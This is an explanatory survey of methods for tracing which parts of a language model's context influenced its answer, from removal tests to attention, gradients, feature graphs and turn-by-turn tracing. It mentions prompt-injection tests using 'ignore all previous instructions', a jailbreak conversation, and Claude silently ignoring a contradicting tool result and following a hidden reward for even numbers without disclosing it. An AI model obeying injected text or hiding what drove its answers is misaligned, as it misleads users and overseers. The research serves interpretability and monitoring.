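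They tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. They compared it with leave-one-out, the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response, and two shortcuts, one based on the model's attention weights and one on its gradients. With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat all four. The attention shortcut came close on Llama-3-8B but did much worse on Phi-3-mini.

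Leave-one-out directly measures how much removing each sentence matters, so no method can beat it at finding the single sentence whose removal matters most. ContextCite's advantage for this task is that it needs fewer runs. ContextCite can also do better at finding larger groups of sentences, because leave-one-out underrates sentences that repeat each other.

ContextCite was less accurate when the researchers scored individual words instead of sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

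To test ContextCite where the right answer was known, the researchers hid text in the context that was designed to take over the response, such as a command to ignore all previous instructions. When these attacks succeeded, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. Most influences in an ordinary chat are much weaker than these attacks, so the result is little evidence that ContextCite would pick out a passing remark about nuts.

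### Faster methods and harder tests

Several later methods reduce the computation needed for attribution. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by reusing calculations that don't change between runs, narrowing the search to promising sections before testing smaller pieces, and substituting a smaller model for the original. *TokenShapley* (2025) calculates exact Shapley values for individual tokens, but it does so for a simpler model that looks up similar passages. Its scores are therefore accurate for the language model only to the extent that the simpler model resembles it.

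With ordinary leave-one-out, twice as many parts require twice as many runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made the number of runs independent of the number of parts. They gave each token a setting that ranges from fully present to fully removed, and changing it gradually hides the token from the model's attention. Working backwards through the model's calculations shows how the output responds to a slight change in every setting at once. Changing the settings in random combinations then shows how that response changes as the tokens are gradually removed.

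The number of runs depends on how much error the user will accept, and it stops growing with context length once the context is long enough. Keeping the error in each score around ε takes on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

Their guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough as the dials turn. They found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model by current standards. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a consumer assistant. It estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would give each vegetarian mention a score of 0.02.

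*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on three open models. In the main comparison, ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score for all nine combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97. AttriBoT scored 0.75 to 0.94, TracLLM 0.64 to 0.82, and TokenShapley 0.11 to 0.56.

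The other measure, the top-1 drop, could rank a different method first. On one set of questions, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked part from the context of Qwen3-8B lowered the log-probability by 92, compared with 45 for ContextCite's top-ranked part. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours methods that work in a similar way. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one part, which the top-1 drop measures, while ContextCite fits a formula to random removals, which the linear datamodeling score tests.

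They therefore added a test based on correct answers. They gave a model six passages and a multiple-choice question about cybersecurity, then measured its accuracy with only the top-ranked passages and with those passages removed. TracLLM came first in seven of nine settings.

The researchers also found more redundancy in this test. When Qwen3-32B received only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest, it kept 57% of the accuracy it had gained from the full set of passages. When they removed that passage and kept the rest, the model lost only 7% of the gain, because the other passages also contained much of what it needed.

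Trinh and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model already knows what a passage says. They trained each model further on some of the documents and compared the scores before and after. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to give lower scores afterwards. The rankings also changed, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers consider this a failure, because the passage contains the same useful information either way. But the lower score is correct as a measure of influence, because the model could now answer without the passage. A low score could therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the scores to distinguish passages the model had trained on from new ones, every method performed at about chance level.

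Abbas and colleagues had similar trouble when they used leave-one-out to tell whether a claim came from the retrieved passages or the model's weights. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where guessing would score 0.5. Their own test, which replaced a fact with a falsehood, suits this purpose better.

### Parts that matter in combination

Scores for individual parts can also mislead when the meaning depends on several parts together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", even though "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it.

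The *interaction* between two parts is the effect they have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For the two vegetarian mentions, it is

v(both) − v(memory alone) − v(turn alone) + v(neither)

= 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.20 = −0.66

A negative interaction means the parts are redundant, and a positive one means they have a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. Reporting this number alongside the scores would show the user that the two mentions can stand in for each other, which neither 0.02 nor 0.35 shows.

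Interactions are hard to find because so many are possible. A context with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX on the assumption that only a few of these groups have a noticeable effect. It removes parts in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each important group changes the results in a recognisable way, so SPEX can identify it without testing every group.

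SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts, and it predicted the effects of random removals about 20% better than methods that score parts separately. In one test, answering a question required information from three of the 128 sentences in the context, and SPEX identified those three as the most important group of three. Kang and colleagues caution that SPEX can fail when many groups matter, and that people may struggle to interpret the interactions it finds.

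SPEX also needs many runs, about 20,000 for a context with 100 parts, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the fact that when a large group of parts matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. It fits a collection of decision trees to the results of random removals, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

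Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear formula fitted with LASSO, the approach ContextCite uses. The linear formula stopped improving with more runs, which suggests that interactions between parts caused the remaining errors. But for 100 parts, Butler and colleagues' experiments used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32. That many runs may be worthwhile for researchers investigating a serious mistake, but hardly for someone who is curious about why an assistant suggested a dinner plan.

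Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini got a changed version of the trolley problem wrong. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. Scoring words individually attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, the researchers found that "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer in combination. They think the model may have learned the familiar puzzle too well. The result is consistent with that explanation, but removing words can't by itself show where the model's tendency came from.

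### Models that return only text

Most of these methods need the probability of the original response, which consumer assistants don't show. Anyone testing such an assistant from outside has to remove part of the prompt, generate a new answer, and measure how much it differs from the original.

*PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to measure the effect of hiding one token of the prompt: the change in log-probabilities, the difference in meaning between the old and new answers, and the number of tokens the two answers share. Only the first requires the model's probabilities. The difference in meaning worked best in a test on classifying the sentiment of sentences.

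Dong and colleagues may have put the log-probabilities at a disadvantage by how they handled missing data. Some models report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and they recorded the log-probability of any missing token as zero, which is the value for a token that is certain to appear. If hiding part of the prompt made a token so unlikely that it dropped off the list, their formula would treat it as having become certain.

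To compare meanings, researchers usually convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how closely the lists match. Naudot and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They asked the model to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, then asked again with different combinations of them removed. The further the new answer was from the original, the more weight they gave to the missing symptoms.

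Naudot and colleagues showed that when answers vary from run to run, Shapley values may not add up to the total change. The calculation uses each combination of symptoms more than once, and the terms don't cancel if the answer differs each time. Saving the first answer for each combination and reusing it makes the values add up, but also makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging over repeated answers makes the scores more stable, though they still may not add up exactly.

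Randomness also limits how small an effect anyone can detect. If someone generates 100 dinner plans, each with a 0.90 chance of being meatless, the share of meatless plans will typically differ from 0.90 by about 0.03 through chance. That is enough to hide the 0.02 difference from removing one vegetarian mention, but the 0.70 difference from removing both would be obvious after a handful of answers.

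For a question about diet, counting the answers that include meat is better than using a general similarity score. The score can pick up irrelevant changes, such as a longer description of the same curry.

The choice of similarity measure can also bias an evaluation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares several methods, partly by using embeddings to judge their explanations. For the method that works from text alone, the researchers scored new answers with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. Using embeddings for both steps would have given this method an unfair advantage, because its scores would have been fitted to the measure used to judge them.

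A second model can also do the scoring. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes an answer from a closed model and has a smaller open model calculate how probable that answer is as parts of the prompt are removed. This avoids the noise of generating new answers and greatly reduces the number of requests to the closed model. But it measures which parts of the prompt make the answer more probable for the smaller model. If the closed model suggested curry because of the user's memory, and the smaller one would have suggested curry to anyone, the memory would get a low score.

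### Damaged contexts and fixed responses

If the output changes when a part is removed, and the comparison accounts for randomness, then the removal caused the change. That is stronger evidence than a citation or a match in meaning. But the removal may have changed the output for some reason other than the loss of the information the tester meant to remove.

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, which makes the last sentence false. Any change in the answer may then come from that false statement instead of from the missing fact about Charlie.

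Conversations have many such connections. If someone deletes the turn in which the user asked for a dinner plan, the later message "make it spicier" has nothing to refer to. ContextCite makes this worse by randomly dropping about half the sentences each time, and the model may respond differently to a text full of gaps than to an ordinary conversation. Kang and colleagues put a placeholder where the text was, which at least shows that something is missing, but a prompt full of placeholders is unusual too.

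*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), like ContextCite, has the model process the original response and records the probability of each token. When a method scores a fixed response this way, earlier parts of the response can reveal information that was removed from the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence depends on the context, but the model can predict the second from the first. Removing the birth year from the context would therefore hardly change the probability of the second sentence, and ContextCite might find no source for it. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this kind of indirect influence in longer conversations by repeating the attribution for earlier turns.

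Measuring the probability of a fixed response also shows little about what the assistant would have said otherwise. Suppose that removing both vegetarian mentions makes the exact wording of the chickpea curry suggestion ten times less likely. The assistant might now suggest chicken, or it might suggest lentil stew, which would keep the plan meatless. The drop in probability could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to generate new answers with and without the mentions and compare the suggestions.

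## Reading influence from the model's internals

Someone with access to a model's internal calculations can examine the run that produced the answer. Removing parts of the context takes many runs and can't show which of two copies of a fact the model used. The internal evidence ranges from heatmaps, which shade the prompt according to a measurement taken inside the model, to written descriptions of what the model was representing at a particular token. Researchers still remove parts of the context to check whether they have interpreted this evidence correctly.

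### Attention weights

A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* move information between tokens. Just before the model writes "chickpea", each head gives every token so far a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. The head then mixes the information stored at those tokens in proportion to the weights. If a head gives "vegetarian" a weight of 0.6, most of the information it passes on comes from that token.

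Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so it produces 1,024 attention weights for each pairing of an answer token with a context token. A heatmap needs a single number for each part of the prompt. The simplest method averages the weights across all heads and answer tokens, then shades tokens with higher averages darker. It scores a sentence by adding up its tokens' scores, so longer sentences tend to score higher.

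A dark patch can be hard to interpret, because the information stored at a token may have come from other tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites studies that found that the numbers at a full stop summarise the sentence before it, and that information about a person or place collects at the last token of the name. The full stop after "I'm vegetarian" could therefore be darker than the word "vegetarian". *Tokengeist* scores whole sentences instead of tokens, to reduce the noise from attention spikes on punctuation and common words.

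### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. For a heatmap, the output is usually the log-probability of the answer, and the inputs are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the lists of numbers that the model starts from. Software can calculate the gradient for every token at once by working back through the calculation from the answer to the prompt, which is called a backward pass. *Gradient times input* turns the result into a score:

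score(i) = xᵢ · ∂ log p(R | X) / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, X is the context and R is the response. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The score estimates how far the log-probability of the response would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant as it shrank. A negative score means the token made the response less likely, so a heatmap of these scores needs two colours.

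The gradient often changes. In the dinner chat, slightly weakening either of the two mentions of vegetarianism would hardly change the plan, so gradient times input would probably score both near zero, as leave-one-out does.

*Integrated gradients* deals with this by starting from a blank prompt, fading the real one in gradually, and averaging the gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

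F is the output of interest, x′ is the blank prompt, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real prompt). The scores add up to the total change in F. If only the two vegetarian mentions faded in, and the model treated them alike, each would score 0.35, the same as its Shapley value and half of the 0.70 that they jointly add to the chance of a meatless plan. The method's weakness is that a half-faded embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so much of the average comes from inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

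### Whether attention explains a prediction

Attention weights are easy to obtain, since the model calculates them anyway, but researchers have argued for years about what they mean. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating them as explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises them as finding that the weights did not correlate well with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed without changing the output much. If a model would suggest the same curry with its attention moved from "vegetarian" to "dinner", the shading on "vegetarian" does little to explain the suggestion. Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, found that attention weights did help predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

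Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an output can have more than one valid explanation, so finding other attention weights that give the same output does not disprove the explanation given by the original ones. They also objected to changing the weights by hand for one example at a time, because a model learns its attention together with all its other parameters and might never produce the substituted weights. When they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a separate, simpler model than the originals.

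Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace expected it to rule out alternatives, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it could be informative without being unique. Both pairs worked mainly with an older type of network that had a single layer of attention, so their results don't settle what an average over a thousand heads can show.

For context attribution, the narrower and more easily tested question is whether attention weights predict what happens when someone removes part of the context. In the ContextCite tests, averaged attention predicted this well for some models but not for others, so a user can't know in advance whether to trust a heatmap of averaged attention.

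### AT2

Averaging counts all heads equally, although they do different things. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini, another small open model, answered a question about an American football game. It wrote that the kicker had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those numbers in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to parts unrelated to the statement. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

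Their method, AT2 (for "Attribution with Attention"), learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a part s of the context is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is the learned coefficient for that head. The sum runs over every head in every layer.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each prompt, they hid about half of the context tokens at random and recorded the log-odds of the original answer, repeating this 32 times. The coefficients started out equal, so AT2 initially just averaged the attention weights. Training then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the tokens left in the context rose and fell as closely as possible with the measured log-odds. AT2 can then score a new prompt from its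 attention weights, without hiding any tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using questions and news articles from four datasets. They compared it with ContextCite's procedure at 32 to 256 removals per answer, and scored both methods by the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. It also worked about as well after training on a general collection of instructions as after training on the type of question in the test, which matters for chat assistants because their users ask about many subjects.

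| Method | One-off cost for each model | Cost for each new answer | Accuracy at predicting removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | None | Attention weights from one run | Close to ContextCite on some models, poor on others |
| Gradient size, ignoring direction | None | One backward pass | Consistently below AT2 |
| ContextCite | None | At least 32 runs | The standard of comparison for AT2 |
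| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than half the time of one run | Similar to ContextCite with many removals |

Training AT2 takes as much compute as explaining 2,000 answers with ContextCite at 32 runs per answer. AT2 is therefore a very good choice for a company that wants to score millions of answers, but a poor one for investigating a few odd replies. The coefficients work for only one model, so a company would have to learn them again for each new model it released.

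AT2 scores can also improve answers. In one set of questions, each prompt contained two useful passages among several distracting ones. Asking again with only the passages AT2 ranked highest gave better answers than the full prompt did. AT2's ranking improved answers more than rankings from ContextCite's procedure at 32 removals or from averaged attention.

Like ContextCite, AT2 adds up a separate score for each part, so it misses redundancy. Its scores are also predictions based on other prompts. When an answer matters a great deal, removing the top-ranked part and running the model again is a worthwhile check that takes only one more run.

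AttnTrace, also from 2025, uses attention to find the passages in a long context that contributed to an output. According to *Tokengeist*, it estimates scores from several runs on random samples of the context. This should help with repeated facts. The two vegetarian mentions may split a head's attention when both are present, but some samples will contain only one, which can then receive all of it. Unlike AT2, which needs no new runs, AttnTrace needs several for each answer.

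### Attribution graphs

Heatmaps connect the prompt directly to the answer without showing the steps in between. *Attribution graphs* are meant to show those steps. They break the model's internal states into *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as vegetarian food. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained for this purpose, learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each internal state from a few of them. A language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

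In the graph, each active feature is a point, and arrows show how strongly it affects features in later layers and, eventually, the answer. The weight of an arrow from feature A to feature B is roughly the activation of A multiplied by the gradient of B with respect to A. This is gradient times input applied to features instead of tokens, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the gradient stays constant.

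Anthropic's researchers used such a graph to explain why its model Claude Opus 4.6 had ignored part of its context. In a test described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told Claude to run code to solve it. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Claude was processing the question, before it called the tool. Both that feature and one for "ends in 92", from the tool's result, fed into the final answer, but the first had the stronger effect. A list of sources might well have included the tool call, even though its result contradicted the answer.

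### Features for whole turns

A graph built from ordinary features grows with every token. Der and colleagues estimate that a chat with 10 turns and 250 tokens in total would need about 128,000 points across four layers. They reduced this to about 5,000 by averaging the model's internal state over each turn and learning features from the averages.

Averaging removes details of individual words and keeps what is common to the whole turn. One test reply wrongly gave 95 as the largest number under 100 that has no 9 in it. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, whereas the ordinary features represented only digits and numerical reasoning. In comparisons judged by a language model, turn-averaged features gave the more complete description of a turn 87.9% of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one turn from others. Given a list of features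 and ten texts, the judge found the right text 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the most strongly activated ordinary ones. Averaging could lose a detail such as a nut allergy mentioned in three words of a long message.

The researchers then tested whether the graphs could identify the instruction behind an answer. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each giving a different instruction, and eight questions that each targeted one paragraph. For example, one paragraph told the assistant to decline cooking questions, and one question asked for a carbonara recipe. For all eight questions, the target paragraph accounted for a larger share of the system prompt's total influence than it did for a neutral question.

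The increases were small, though. The cooking paragraph's share rose from 9.1% with the neutral question to 9.6% with the carbonara question, when an equal split among the 12 paragraphs would give each 8.3%. The paragraph giving the assistant's name had 20.2% with the neutral question. The carbonara shares alone give little reason to pick out the cooking paragraph, and a user with one puzzling answer has no neutral question to compare them with. The researchers also assumed which paragraph was responsible based on the design of each question, and did not remove paragraphs to confirm which ones the answer depended on.

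Their longest example is a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. In it, the assistant first refuses, then complies, and finally produces repetitive text. The full graph had 7,239 points and 10.4 million arrows. Software cut it to about 1,300 points and 110,000 arrows, and the researchers traced a path through the rest by hand. A feature for repetitive text in the last answer led back to one for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. That feature led back to others for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When the researchers repeated this with ordinary features, the path led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format.

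The turn-averaged path gives a more coherent explanation, but that explanation is only plausible until someone tests it, and the researchers chose both the conversation and the path. The collection also dates from 2023, while the model they examined, Qwen-2.5-7B, came out in 2024, so a different model must have written the replies. The graph traces how Qwen processes the conversation, which may differ from what happened inside the model that broke down.

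Der and colleagues tested the arrows on 300 other conversations by nudging a feature in one turn and measuring the change in the feature at the other end of the arrow. The direction of the change almost always matched the graph. The size matched less well, especially for turn-averaged features and in longer conversations, where indirect effects that the gradient misses build up. Nudging a feature also differs from deleting a turn, which changes many features at once and by larger amounts.

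Anthropic published this work in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Translating internal activity into text

Reading a graph takes time and expertise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to describe internal states in English instead. Their *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives the internal state at a single token and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state ĥ is close to the original h, by minimising the average of

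‖h − ĥ‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt state should be further from the original. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the original states. But the formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable largely because the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of text.

These descriptions helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". A heatmap might have highlighted "vodka", and many readers would have found that convincing. The researchers eventually found much of the explanation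 outside the context, in training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

The descriptions also contain invented details at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but to test claims about what the model was thinking, they had to look for effects on its behaviour.

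In one such test, the user asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number, which already showed that the system prompt influenced the answer. The descriptions indicated that Claude was representing the reward for even numbers. The researchers edited them to mention a penalty instead, converted the edited text back into an internal state, and added the difference to Claude's state at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, although the researchers note that Claude's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

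A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an internal state into individual words. It averages gradients over many tokens, and some gradients are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar states and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

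By December 2026, Anthropic had made this kind of work a priority. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its products. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

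Lindsey also explains that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its context drove its decision. A user asking about the curry wants to know much the same thing. However, people using these tools for monitoring can tolerate some invented details if they investigate the flagged conversations, while a user who reads that the assistant was "thinking about the nut allergy" would have no follow-up investigation to rely on.

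### Checks and access

Internal evidence is most useful where removal fails, as with the two vegetarian mentions. The attention weights or features from the original run might indicate that the model relied mostly on the saved memory rather than the later turn. Removal can't confirm this because it can't distinguish between the two mentions. AT2's record of predicting the effects of removal in other cases gives some reason to trust its scores here, though less than a direct test would.

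Users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can't apply any of these methods to their own conversations, because the apps return only text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders that anyone can try, but these work on open models, not on Claude.

Outsiders can run the same conversation through an open model and examine that model instead of the closed one. *Tokengeist* does this with conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and found that the same attribution methods performed best whether or not the examined model had written the text. However, it tested whether the methods found the turns containing the information behind a statement, which is closer to support than to influence. As with RoPE-LIME, the scores describe the stand-in model and may not hold for the closed one. An outsider would also have to guess the hidden instructions and memories that ChatGPT received.

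The company has the full context and the model's internal states, so it could record the attention weights while the model writes its answer. Scoring the context with AT2 would then add less than half the time of one run. The company could also check a sample of the scores by removing the top-ranked parts of the context, but users would have to trust the company's result.

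## Tracing an answer back through earlier turns

Attribution methods usually treat the context as one block of text and score each part against the answer, but in a conversation, the model wrote much of that text itself. Suppose the user says "I can't eat nuts" and the assistant replies, "Got it: nut-free, quick, and nothing that needs an oven." Ten turns later, it suggests a curry topped with pumpkin seeds, "which are safe for you". The model may have relied on its own list rather than the user's remark. If so, a method that scores the whole chat in one pass would point to the list. That may be correct, but it doesn't show the user where the information came from or whether the assistant recorded it accurately.

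Deleting the user's remark has a similar problem. With the list still in place, the deletion would barely change the curry, just as deleting one of two vegetarian mentions barely changed it. But if the user had never mentioned nuts, the assistant would not have written "nut-free". To measure that effect, someone has to delete the remark and regenerate every later assistant turn, not only the last one.

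### Following the chain backwards

*Tokengeist* traces a span to its origin one step at a time. It uses the term *provenance collapse* for the problem above, in which the original source gets a low score because a later assistant turn has incorporated its content. The method builds a graph of turns, with arrows from each turn to the earlier turns it drew on.

1. Take the span and all the turns before it.
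2. Score every earlier sentence with an existing method, such as averaged attention, AT2 or ContextCite. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
3. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
4. If the user or the company wrote a kept turn, stop there, because the information entered the conversation at that point.
5. If a kept turn is a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool. This step needs no scoring, since the model didn't write the result.
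6. Whenever the trace reaches an assistant turn, return to step 1 and explain that whole turn using the turns before it.

The trace goes back at most eight steps. The software then discards any arrow whose score is below 85% of the strongest arrow from the same turn.

The researchers' main example is a customer-service chat in which an airline's assistant tells the user that their insurance will cover a cancelled booking.

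| Turn | Written by | Content | Place in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Assistant | "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" | The span to explain |
| 27 | Tool | Confirmation that the booking is cancelled | Gets the highest score in a single pass |
| 24 | Assistant | Decision that the user is eligible | Leads to turns 23 and 9 |
| 23 | User | Health reason for cancelling | Trace stops |
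| 9 | Tool | Booking record with an insurance field | Leads through the assistant's lookups to turn 3 |
| 3 | User | User ID | Trace stops |

Someone given turn 27 as the explanation couldn't check the claim, because that turn doesn't mention insurance. They would need turns 23 and 9. Turn 3 only shows how the assistant found the booking.

### How often the trace reaches the source

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,970 spans from 685 conversations in two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. In these conversations, assistants use tools for tasks such as booking flights, handling shop orders and arranging medical appointments. Each span has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest path from a span to a source averages 3.6 steps in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, and the maximum across both is 17.

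The main measure is *source recall*, the share of original sources that a method reaches. With averaged attention, a single pass reached 11% to 38% of them, depending on the model and collection, while the step-by-step trace reached 82% to 94%. The researchers did the scoring with four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. The table gives average source recall across the four.

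| Scoring method | ConFETTI, one pass | ConFETTI, step by step | TauBench, one pass | TauBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 33.7% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 86.9% |
| AT2 | 39.1% | 92.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| AttnTrace | 46.8% | 86.6% | 28.1% | 64.8% |
| ContextCite | 39.1% | 83.9% | 24.0% | 78.2% |
| Similarity in meaning | 58.5% | 80.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

A step-by-step trace raised both recall and a combined score that also penalises wrong turns. Recall alone is not enough to judge the method, because a step-by-step trace returns more turns than a single pass, which would raise recall even if many of them were wrong. For Llama with averaged attention on TauBench, the combined score rose from 24 to 68 out of 100.

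The number of steps to a source and its distance in turns each affect whether a single pass finds it. In ConFETTI, a single pass found 65% of sources that were one step away and within four turns of the span. It found only 30% of sources that were also within four turns but two or three steps away, and only 32% of one-step sources that were ten or more turns back.

The scorer in the last row of the table compares the meaning of two pieces of text without using the model's internals, yet with step-by-step tracing it reached more than three-quarters of the sources. High source recall is therefore closer to evidence that the sources support the answer than evidence that they influenced it. The similarity scorer did much worse at identifying which turn led to which, scoring 37 out of 100 on ConFETTI against 70 for averaged attention.

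Tracing needs little compute when the scorer itself needs little. With averaged attention as the scorer, tracing took about 0.6 seconds per span on ConFETTI and 1.2 seconds on TauBench, using one data-centre graphics processor.

### Reading a transcript from another model

In the main tests, the four models read conversations they had not written, such as GPT-4.1's in TauBench. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had Llama and Qwen regenerate the assistant turns and then trace their own text. With averaged attention, Llama's source recall on its own TauBench transcripts rose from 31% when tracing in one pass to 89% when tracing step by step, similar to the result on GPT-4.1's text. This comparison covers only spans whose entire path the model had reproduced, and those paths tended to be short.

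The researchers checked 36 turns written by Llama to see whether attention calculated afterwards matched attention when Llama wrote the turn. The two were almost identical when the researchers kept the system prompt Llama had at the time. When they removed it, the three highest-ranked turns stayed the same in at most two of the 36 cases. Someone tracing a ChatGPT conversation doesn't have its hidden system prompt, so their trace may find where a fact appears in the chat but is poor evidence of what ChatGPT relied on.

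### What the reference graphs leave out

Language models produced the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the spans, and then it and three other OpenAI models each drew a graph for every span. Software usually picked the final graph by majority vote. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and judged 95% to be correct or to have only minor problems, but that sample came from the first round, before the researchers improved the instructions and added the other models. One researcher also settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph. The models agreed often, though models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

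These models judged what each span needed by reading the transcript, not by testing the effect of changing earlier turns. Their instructions were to favour specific facts, such as dates, amounts and ID numbers, and to leave out turns that only stated a general goal. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about why an assistant suggested curry over stew, or why it kept the answer short. The researchers also caution that they haven't tested deep chains in ordinary chats without tools.

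A chain can lead to a turn that had no effect on the answer, even when every link is correct. When *Tokengeist* reaches the assistant's list of dinner rules, it traces the sources of the whole list, including "nothing that needs an oven", so the trace could lead from "safe for you" to the user's remark about a broken oven. That remark did influence the list, and the list influenced the sentence about pumpkin seeds, but the oven has nothing to do with whether the seeds are safe.

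### Finding where a mistake began
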